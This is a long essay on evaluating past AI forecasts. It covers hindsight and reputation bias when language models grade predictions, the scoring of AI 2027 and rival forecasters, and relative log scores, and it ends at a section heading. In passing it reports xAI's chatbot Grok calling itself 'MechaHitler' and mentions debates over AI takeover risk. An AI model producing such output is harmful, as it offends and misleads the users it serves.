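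An extraction prompt that Spicer posted online as jonnyspicer tells the model to avoid vague language and, if the text gives no timeframe, to choose "a reasonable resolution year". An open-ended claim that should stay pending then gets a deadline that its author can miss. A better prompt would ask for the author's exact words with the surrounding sentences and let the model answer "no deadline".

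To measure how often the model merged, split, strengthened or weakened predictions, the scorer can have people compare a random sample of the extracted predictions with the original text. A simple program could also flag any date or number that doesn't appear in the source. People have to read some whole passages themselves to find predictions the model missed. o3-mini overlooked several of Kokotajlo's predictions about what AI would still fail to do, including one that AI systems wouldn't cleverly deceive people. A model that tends to miss such predictions will distort the record of anyone who often predicts that little will change.

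### Models that know the outcome

A model needs information about what happened to grade an outcome, but Belem and colleagues found that this information can distort how the model interprets the original forecast. Lehner and colleagues had different people interpret the forecasts and grade the outcomes. Splitting these tasks between separate model calls doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model that interprets the forecast may have learned the outcome in training.

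Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 470 resolved Metaculus questions. If the instruction worked, a model would do equally well on questions settled before and after its training data ended. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) report in *Reading or Remembering?*, a review of research on this problem, that telling a model to ignore what it knows leaves a 52% gap to true ignorance.

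Changing the date in the prompt is another way to detect the problem. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) asked models for two economic forecasts from the same information, changing only the forecast date. A model that used only that information should have given the same answer both times, but none of the tested models passed. A scorer could ask a model twice how confident an essay from 2001 sounds, telling it first that the current year is 2002 and then that it is 2026. If the answers differ, the model isn't relying on the text alone.

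*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for hindsight bias in a similar way, by checking whether a model's estimate moves towards the true value when the prompt includes that value. This works best for obscure predictions. If the model already remembers the outcome, including it in the prompt may not change its estimate, and a biased model will appear to pass.

Web search can also reveal outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of a model that searches for "Google stock price analysis" and finds an article reporting the price it was supposed to forecast. When the researchers removed suspicious forecasts, their system's measured performance barely changed, although about 80% of the removed forecasts had no such leak. A scorer who wants a model to interpret a prediction without hindsight should turn search off for that step and turn it on only to establish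 what happened.

### Models that recognize the author

A model's training data may include an old essay along with years of argument about its author. If that data describes Kurzweil as right 86% of the time, or Marcus as always wrong about AI, the model may grade the author's reputation instead of the prediction. Removing the name may not be enough, since many models would probably still attribute a passage about AI going "FOOM" to Yudkowsky or his debate with Hanson.

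To measure this effect, a scorer could have the model grade each passage in four versions:

- with the real author's name
- with no name
- with no name and the wording paraphrased
- with someone else's name

If the same 50 passages average 1.2 on Arb's scale under Kurzweil's name and 0.9 under an invented one, the difference of 0.3 comes from the name. After the model grades an anonymous passage, the scorer should also ask it to guess who wrote the passage. If it usually guesses correctly, the passages aren't really anonymous. A paraphrase can change the meaning as well as the style, so people should first confirm that it makes the same claim as the original.

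There seems to be no published test of this kind on graders of old predictions. The closest evidence comes from finance. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Glasserman and Lin in which trades based on GPT's readings of news headlines did better after the researchers removed the company names, even for a period covered by the model's training data. The names apparently distorted the model's readings more than its memory of later prices improved them. An author's name might similarly distort a grade even if the model has no information about how the prediction turned out.

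We also can't easily tell whether a model was trained on a particular essay. Arunkumar and colleagues tested two methods that try to infer this from how predictable a text is to a model. The results mostly reflected when a document was written and what type it was. Searching the training data is more reliable, but few developers make that possible. One such search showed that the US central bank documents in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, ended a year before the model's stated cutoff.

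### Models that share the same opinions

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time.

Current models often disagree. Lenz Research, the research arm of a fact-checking company, asked five AI systems to rate 997 user-submitted claims on a five-step scale from true to false. The systems were not unanimous on 63% of the claims, and on 23% at least two of them were two or more steps apart. In an earlier version of the study, two systems chose the same verdict between 53% and 75% of the time, depending on the pair. The pair that agreed most was Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, and these should hardly be counted as separate raters because they are the same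 model.

But agreement between models from different companies can be misleading, because the models learn from much of the same text. If most online commentary says that Marcus was wrong, Claude and ChatGPT may both repeat it. Goldblatt admitted that using language models to judge claims about language models was circular, and he had no "clean answer" to this. A scorer could check for repeated opinions by including some predictions for which the popular verdict and the primary sources disagree. Models that give the popular verdict on these are probably repeating an opinion, however many of them agree.

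### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have also trained language models only on text from before a fixed date, so the models contain no information about later events. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such chat models, with a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. A scorer could give a 2001 essay to the version whose training text ends in December 2000. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several other families, including one with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

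Later text can still get into the training data by accident. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on books and records from before 1914. They then asked it and other historical models about 1,744 events and counted the answers that added correct information to the question:

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
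|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The leakage rates are low partly because the models don't know much. TypewriterLM leaked more than Talkie-1930 relative to what each knew about the period before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by their first volume. Talkie-1930 also leaked in another test, where it correctly named the US president in 1936. Questions about events can't detect subtler leaks, such as modern social values, which can enter when developers use a modern model's answers to train a historical one to chat.

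A model can also beat chance on questions about the future when no outcomes have leaked. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured how often a model gave a strong quarter a higher chance of being strong than it gave a weak one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. A date-limited model, whose training data ended in 2011, got 60% for 2012 to 2024, presumably from general associations with dates and periods. One set of date-limited models got 79% on whether interest rates had gone up or down. To test whether a modern model has memorized outcomes, a scorer should therefore compare it with date-limited models on the same questions rather than with chance. In the growth test, six of seven modern models did better than the date-limited models from He's family.

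The main weakness of date-limited models is that they are not very capable. He's models have about 1.5 billion parameters, and even Llama 3 8B, which is about five times larger, handled probability words poorly. TypewriterLM scored 28% on a set of hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Models like these may be free of hindsight but still misunderstand an ironic or heavily qualified passage.

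For now, date-limited models are more useful for checking modern ones than for replacing them. A scorer could give both kinds of model the same passages, including famous predictions and passages on obscure topics that human readers have already interpreted. Hindsight is probably influencing the modern model if the date-limited model agrees with people on the obscure passages, and the modern model differs from it mainly on the famous predictions, always in the direction of what happened. If the date-limited model can't match people on the obscure passages, the scorer shouldn't use its readings.

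## Recent AI forecasts graded by their authors and by others

Most of the authors whose predictions Arb and Luu graded had little reason to expect anyone to check, but some recent AI forecasters have invited checking and graded themselves. The annual State of AI Report (2026) closes with about ten predictions for the coming year, and its authors grade them in the next edition. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among their 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits, well below the 86% Kurzweil gave himself.

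Those predictions are separate, so a grader can score them one at a time. Scenarios are harder to grade because each is a connected story, and its authors include many details without saying how likely each one is.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026).

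They estimated a "pace of progress" for the numerical predictions to measure how fast AI was progressing compared with the story. A pace of 1 means that AI is progressing as fast as the story predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. If everything in a story happened one month late, a strict grader would mark every date wrong, but the pace would still be close to 1.

For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so by this method its pace was 2/6, or 0.33, of the scenario's.

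A grader can also fix the date and compare the gains. The scenario has a valuation of $1 trillion in April 2026. If the value rose by a steady percentage each month from June 2025, it would have been about $758 billion at the end of 2025, a gain of $458 billion. OpenAI actually gained $200 billion, or 44% of that. Lifland later gave 44% as the authors' figure for valuation, though they may have reached it differently.

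He also said that valuation and revenue together averaged 80%, which implies a pace of about 116% for revenue. The authors combined the predictions within each category in this way, then took the mean or median across categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, and the authors chose 65% as the headline figure.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
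| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Late 2025 was about where the authors had placed early 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

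One outside reader was surprised that the grade was as low as 65%, since reality had felt only a little slower than the forecast, and another would have given it 75–80%.

### Choices that change the figure

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so that one subject accounts for nearly half the weight in a simple average. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That reason is sensible, and the choice made its scenario look worse. But the same data could support anything from 58% to 84%, so a scorer should choose the weights before seeing the results.

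The authors also had to decide which version of their forecast to grade. METR, a research organization, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. That length has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' forecasting model. But the graph the authors published in 2025 contained an error, and growth has been only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it showed. The authors reported both figures, which is good practice when a published forecast differs from the intended one.

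The starting point matters most for the speed-up of AI research, which grew at only 17% of the predicted pace. Suppose the authors thought in April 2025 that AI was speeding up research by 20%, and predicted 40% by December. Later studies convince them that the real figures were 5% in April and 23% in December. The speed-up then grew by 18 points out of a predicted 20, or 90% of the predicted pace. Measured from the published starting point of 20%, it grew by only 3 points, or 15% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo thinks the authors were hard on themselves by using the second method, since the rate of growth was close to what they expected. But the second method is the better guide to when AI will reach a given level, because it takes into account that the speed-up started lower than they thought.

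The test used to score a forecast sometimes changes after the forecast is made. After the scenario came out, a corrected version replaced OSWorld, which measures how well AI operates a computer. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that one model's score rose from 28% to 36% on the new version while another's fell from 38% to 31%. It treats the two versions as comparable because skilled people score around 70% on both. That is reasonable for a rough comparison, but a shift of seven or eight points could easily turn a near miss into a hit. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* thought OSWorld probably had serious grading problems anyway. In February 2026 OpenAI said that some tests in SWE-bench Verified, the source of the scenario's clearest numerical miss, were flawed and that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

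### Why the estimate rose towards 75%

In August 2026 the authors graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged, and uses 75% as a working figure.

Events account for part of the rise. A few months after the first grading, Lifland said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations had roughly caught up with it. But the authors also changed which measures they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions because these were old, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. They also began grading the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately.

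Changes like these can move the average even if nothing happens in the world. Suppose five categories have paces of 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.05, which average 0.65. If the grader drops the lowest because its date has passed, the average rises to 0.76. The real changes didn't all move the average in the same direction, since the old computing predictions had mostly been on pace. To find out how much of the rise came from events, someone would have to apply the August list to the February data.

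Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not for judging the authors, because a prediction that failed in mid-2025 is still a miss.

The largest error in the August grading was about how much the public cares about AI. The authors had chosen a survey to measure this, and it showed no increase. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters are most likely to doubt a measure when the result goes against them. The fair course is to record the miss and name a new measure for future forecasts.

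The authors use the pace to adjust their forecasts. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event 21 months into the story would happen at 28 months, and at 60% it would happen at 35. Roughly this calculation moves their forecast for the automation of coding from early 2027 to mid-2027 or early 2028.

### Grading the parts without numbers

For the rest of the story, Lifland and Kokotajlo quoted the text and wrote a short comment under each passage. They used no rubric and gave no count, but concluded that most of these predictions were on pace.

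Some of the comments are strict. The scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals 3–9 months behind, but the authors say the real gap between the top US companies was more like 0–2 months. They give themselves little credit for describing how companies train models to follow written rules, because companies already did this when the scenario came out.

Other grades are more lenient. The story says that coding AIs take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors didn't think this was especially common, but they judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because people were letting AI work more independently. They also counted the prediction about help with bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safety classifications. A reader objected that the companies had acted as a precaution, which is weaker evidence than showing that their models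 could help an attacker.

One prediction was that AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. Users had provoked only some of what Grok said, so the authors left the grade open. They can fairly appeal to the exception because they wrote it beforehand.

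Readers also found things the authors had missed. One pointed out that OpenBrain seems to keep its best model to itself for months in the story, while real companies now release theirs much sooner. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The same reader gave the claim about "frequently" updated models a B or B−, because the scenario never said how often "frequently" meant. An outsider with a full list of the story's claims would be less likely to skip one.

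Claims about whether an AI has the right goals may stay ungraded for much longer. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade them until something goes badly wrong.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes a lot to "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that "he got it all right", then immediately listed some exceptions. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Jonny Spicer's grades in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* are less enthusiastic:

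| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Spicer gave totals of 8 and 6 for the middle columns, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. With half credit for ambiguous predictions, the overall share is 67%. Spicer called this impressive, and it probably is for a story written before ChatGPT existed. The share fell each year, as one would expect if small errors accumulate, though the yearly counts are small.

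Three passages show how much the grades depend on the rules.

In the scenario, the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024. The prediction is clearly worded, but the restrictions came in late 2022, and Alexander lists it as an exception. A grader would count it as a hit if they read the date as a deadline, but not if they required the right date.

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 hype would begin to fade, and that chatbots would be fun to talk to but would gain users more slowly because they had already captured most of their audience. One reader thought this was "completely on the money" and that Spicer had graded it too low. The prediction combines a checkable claim about user growth with a claim about hype, and whether hype faded depends on whom you ask.

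Alexander counts the prediction that AI-generated propaganda would rise as a failure. Kokotajlo has conceded that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", which is a slightly different verdict, because propaganda could be widespread and still persuade nobody. Either way, events did not go as Kokotajlo expected.

Kokotajlo also expected AI to master Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. The chip restrictions came a little over a year after he wrote, instead of nearly three, which is a pace of about 2.5. Averaging paces can hide such errors, because events that came too early partly cancel out those that came too late. A scenario with one pace of 0.5 and another of 1.5 would average 1 and look perfectly on schedule, even though both predictions were wrong. A scorer should therefore publish the spread of the individual paces with the average.

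### Gary Marcus's yearly lists

The AI sceptic Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions* (2025) and sorted them by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct.

If "high confidence" means 90%, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about 15 hits, close to the 16 he got. His Brier score would be 0.057, better than the Canadian intelligence analysts' 0.074, but he graded his own predictions.

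One of Marcus's 17 predictions was that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2025. That looks safe now, but other forecasters expected more from AI that year. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside review of many people's forecasts, grades Musk's prediction "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. The grade therefore supports Marcus with some reservation. The same review records that another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which didn't happen.

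Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet about 2027. The list and the number make this prediction easy to grade. But Marcus wrote at the time that he wouldn't be shocked if AI solved none of the tasks, so his threshold left plenty of room for error.

Marcus claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were correct and asked a critic to examine the list. The critic compared each prediction with its opposite and asked which fitted events better. This is a useful test of wording. The opposite of "7–10 GPT-4 level models" is fewer than seven or more than ten, which someone can count. Marcus also predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption", and nobody can state the opposite without first deciding how much adoption is modest. Another item predicted no GPT-5 or a disappointing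 one, so the release of GPT-5 would have proved him wrong only if people agreed it wasn't disappointing.

Marcus's opponents also made some of the predictions he got right. Marcus credits himself with predicting that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would be unreliable in 2025. *AI 2027* likewise described the agents of mid-2025 as "in practice unreliable", and AI Futures Project graded that passage as broadly accurate. Marcus and *AI 2027* disagree sharply about what comes next, but if both were equally confident that agents would be unreliable, the result gives no reason to prefer either.

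### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. *How did Leo do* (2026), by Jamie Harris, used Claude to check the essay's main claims against the evidence available in March 2026. One commenter thought Aschenbrenner had done very well, except perhaps on the race with China, which was central to his argument. Another corrected a figure for Anthropic's revenue.

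A few months later, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. The scorecard also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes later events harder to explain away.

A prediction graded "on track" is still pending. If "on track" counts as a hit, Aschenbrenner has three hits and one miss, but possibly none of the three is settled yet. His claim about AGI could still prove false on the last day of 2027, no matter how well the trends leading up to it have held.

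### Many details in one story

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the scenario's authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They knew that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth working out even when any particular one was unlikely. If a story has 20 independent details that are each 80% likely, it has only about a 1% chance of coming true in full, but on average 16 of the details will come true. A critic who rejects the whole scenario over one wrong detail is grading the claim that every detail would come true, which its authors didn't make.

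A writer who picks the most likely next event at every step may not end up with the most likely story. Suppose event A has a 60% chance and event B has a 40% chance. Three equally likely things could follow A, so each story that begins with A has a 20% chance. One particular thing follows B 90% of the time, so that story has a 36% chance, even though A is the better forecast of the first event.

The details also tend to succeed or fail together. If investors lose interest in AI, valuations, data centres and perhaps research will all fall behind at once. When n predictions have errors with the same correlation r between every pair, their average is about as informative as

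n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent predictions. With 15 predictions and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. The 15 numbers in the first grading of *AI 2027* may therefore say much less about its authors than 15 unrelated hits and misses would.

A good record on a forecast's early details is also weak evidence about its ending. *AI 2027* describes fairly steady progress until early 2027 and then an explosion, and many people who reject the explosion expected 2025 to go much the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect equally fast gains on benchmarks and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure.

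Authors can make scenarios much easier to grade by saying how likely the important details are. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for forecasts in five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics. In each area, its author named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Scenario writers could do the same for the claims they want graded, and mark the details that only fill out the story.

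## Comparing a forecaster with what others believed at the time

A forecaster deserves little credit for a correct prediction if informed people already expected the same thing, and a miss may be excusable if everyone else missed too. A scorer therefore needs a baseline, which is the probability that informed people gave the same event when the forecaster made the prediction.

### A relative log score

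Let p be the forecaster's probability and b the baseline's. The relative log score is

log₂(p / b) if the event happens, log₂((1 − p) / (1 − b)) if it does not

This is the forecaster's log score minus the baseline's, measured in bits. A score of one bit means that she gave twice as much probability to what happened as the baseline did. Suppose that she gives an event a 90% chance:

| Baseline | Her score if it happens | Her score if it does not |
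|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.08 | +1.00 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| 10% | +3.17 | −3.17 |

If a forecaster said an event was 90% likely and informed people at the time said the same, she neither gains nor loses, whether or not it happens. If they said 95%, she gains if the event doesn't happen, because she was less sure than they were.

A baseline can also make a miss look worse. In 2021 a PhD student's adviser asked him to forecast how well AI would do at mathematics by July 2025. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he predicted a score of 30% on a benchmark called MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. He later joined OpenAI and in 2025 announced a result that showed how far off he had been. By his own account others had expected more progress than he did, so he can't excuse the miss by saying that nobody foresaw it.

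Now suppose that a forecaster gives a 50% chance to an event that the baseline puts at 5%. If it happens, she gains log₂(0.50 / 0.05), or about 3.3 bits. If it doesn't, she loses about 0.9 bits, because log₂(0.50 / 0.95) is −0.93. If she makes many such forecasts and a share q of the events happen, her average score is

3.32q − 0.93(1 − q)

which is positive when q is more than about 22%.

She can therefore beat the baseline while being badly overconfident. If she makes 100 of these forecasts and 25 of the events happen, she finishes 13.6 bits ahead, even though her probabilities were twice as high as they should have been. Someone who said 25% each time would have finished 32.5 bits ahead. A reader could reasonably trust the forecaster more than her contemporaries about what to worry about, while halving the probabilities she gives.

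Under the Brier score, she beats the baseline only if the share of events that happen is above 27.5%, the midpoint between 5% and 50%. If 25 out of 100 events happen, she beats the baseline on the log score but loses to it on the Brier score.

### Peer scores on forecasting platforms

Metaculus's Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others' log scores, multiplied by 100. If three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, and it happens, their Peer scores are about +93, +22 and −115. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so nobody can do well just by answering easy questions. Metaculus recommends the Peer score for comparing people who don't have time to answer all the same questions.

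The site's Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat 50% instead of with other people's forecasts. Someone who gives aliens a 2% chance of landing this year gets 97 points out of a possible 100 if they don't arrive, though hardly anyone thought they would. If everybody else also said 2%, the forecaster's Peer score is zero. Scoring an AI sceptic against 50% would similarly give him credit for rejecting things that nobody expected.

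The group's median is a harder baseline to beat than a typical person, because the median usually beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. An older score, which Metaculus began replacing in late 2023, compares each forecaster with the median of the others. Metaculus hides the median at the start of many tournament questions because people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it.

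Metaculus normally averages scores over the time a question is open. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for ten years, while the crowd says 5% for the first five years and 20% for the rest. If the event happens, she averages 2.3 bits above the crowd, mostly because of the early years. If it doesn't, she averages 0.8 bits below the crowd. An essay usually gives only one forecast at one date, so the scorer has to compare it with opinion at that date.

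### When the field moves towards a pioneer

Yudkowsky's defenders wanted to credit him before any outcome was known, because many people had come to agree with him. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo said that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he considered this much better evidence than Garfinkel's examples. Ngo also pointed to a list of Yudkowsky's claims that Christiano agreed with, and he expected many other researchers to accept them too.

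Gwern said that the organizations now studying AI risk would not exist without Yudkowsky. Garfinkel had cited a survey in which researchers gave less weight to a sudden AI takeover than they had when they entered the field. Gwern accused him of a double standard, arguing that if this small movement away from Yudkowsky's views counts against Yudkowsky, the much larger movement towards them should count in his favour.

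Garfinkel agreed that this was a positive part of Yudkowsky's record, but he replied with a hypothetical about someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but their new estimates were still closer to 0% than to 50%. Garfinkel didn't think this would show that the forecaster was better calibrated than the people who raised their estimates. She might have had valuable insights that others had missed and still have lacked the evidence for 50%.

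The five years in Garfinkel's example are now over, and there was no such war. If other people started at 1% and moved to 5%, the early forecaster scores 0.99 bits worse than their first estimate and 0.93 bits worse than their second, so their move towards her makes almost no difference. The absence of a war isn't strong evidence against her, since it favours the others by only about 2 to 1. The case that she was overconfident rests mainly on what she could have known in 2020.

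A forecaster can't get credit for predicting an outcome until it happens, but it can still be informative if other people come to agree with the forecaster before then. How informative depends on why they changed their minds. It would be impressive if a hundred researchers reached Yudkowsky's conclusions without having read him. But if the same essays persuaded all of them, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to a hundred. People convinced of a danger are also more likely to take a job working on it. Garfinkel mentions in a footnote that, as a result, people who study AI risk may overestimate it.

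Gwern's claim that the organizations exist because of Yudkowsky therefore weakens part of his argument. It supports crediting Yudkowsky with influence, but it also makes the opinions of people in those organizations less independent of his. Gwern's better example is Holden Karnofsky, who by Gwern's account saw no problem when he first met these ideas in 2007. Karnofsky assumed that AI experts had good arguments against them, then discovered that the experts had hardly thought about the question. The agreement of a sceptic who looked for counterarguments is stronger evidence than the agreement of a recruit. But Karnofsky could take the risk seriously without accepting Yudkowsky's probability, and Garfinkel was disputing the probability.

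Gwern is right about the double standard. Researchers who came to doubt a sudden takeover may also have followed one another, and Gwern noted that some may have begun to worry more about other routes to catastrophe, so neither shift in opinion shows who was right.

A scorer who gives credit for an early idea has to check who had it first. Gwern described Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* as largely Yudkowsky's ideas under another name. Another commenter produced a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. That idea later became a central premise of the case for AI risk, and Bostrom held it before Yudkowsky did.

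### When a spectacular hit is a bad sign

A person who correctly predicts something almost nobody expected gets a very high relative score for that event. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can indicate poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme outcomes. This makes them more likely to be among the few who predict one correctly.

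In a made-up example, 100 forecasters each judge 20 new products, one of which will be a huge hit. Eighty of the forecasters are careful and 20 are rash.

| | Careful | Rash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of spotting the real hit | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of calling any other product a hit | 0.5% | 30% |
| Forecasters expected to spot the real hit | 8 | 10 |
| Share of all judgements that are right | 95% | 69% |

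Of the 18 people who correctly predicted the hit, ten are rash, although rash forecasters make up only a fifth of the whole group. A magazine that interviewed one of the 18 would probably be interviewing someone with poor judgement. When careful forecasters predict a hit, they are right about half the time, compared with about 8% of the time for rash ones.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* supports the model with two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the survey data as three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The experts who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. Denrell (2013), *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the most accurate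 people overall were those closest to conventional wisdom, but that people regarded the contrarians with one or two big successes as the real sages.

Someone who foresaw the success of large neural networks when most experts dismissed them could be a careful forecaster or a rash one. To tell which, a scorer has to count the person's other surprising predictions. Denrell and Fang's conclusion is about accuracy over many forecasts, so it isn't a reason to ignore every unusual warning. A reader who wants early notice of rare disasters may accept several false alarms for each real one, but she needs to know how many false alarms the forecaster raised.

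### Where a baseline can come from

**Surveys of AI researchers** are the most direct source for a baseline, if someone asked nearly the same question in nearly the same year. A survey about "human-level AI" can't supply the baseline for a prediction about AI writing most software. The survey that Garfinkel and Gwern argued over covered a dozen organizations, including MIRI, so it is a poor independent baseline for Yudkowsky. A survey of all machine-learning researchers would be more independent, though many of them may never have thought about the question.

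**Collections of dated predictions** go further back, because a scorer can assemble them from old books and interviews. But they leave out people who never published a date. Someone who thought in 1995 that human-level AI was centuries away, or that the question was silly, had little reason to publish one. The median date in such a collection will be too early, so an enthusiast will look more typical of the period than he was.

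Forecasting platforms record exact wording, dates and probabilities. But their users are self-selected, and one person can move the price a lot in a small market.

**Forecasting tournaments** ask a chosen group the same questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 experts and superforecasters who made predictions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI achieved:

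| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. A person who gave the MMLU result a 25% chance would get no credit against the experts and 1.8 bits against the superforecasters. The scorer can't choose between the groups by their overall accuracy, because they were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. She should choose one group in advance or report both scores.

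These forecasters expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. The four AI surprises are also not fully independent, since they all stem from the same rapid progress in language models.

A relative score doesn't show when a whole group was wrong. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold, as her colleagues did, gets a relative score of zero, even though a reader who relied on any of their forecasts would have been badly misled. A scorer should therefore publish the ordinary score next to the relative one.

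The tournament also supports Muehlhauser's idea of using the existing trend as a baseline. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants was much more accurate than the individuals, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the formulas' success partly to questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. A scorer could apply the formulas to a 1999 prediction about chip speeds, using only figures published by then. They can't be applied to a claim that AI will be dangerous, because there is no series of numbers to continue.

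A forecaster who does better than contemporaries on short-term questions may not do better on long-term ones. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so it did not support either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

### What is missing for the 1990s and 2000s

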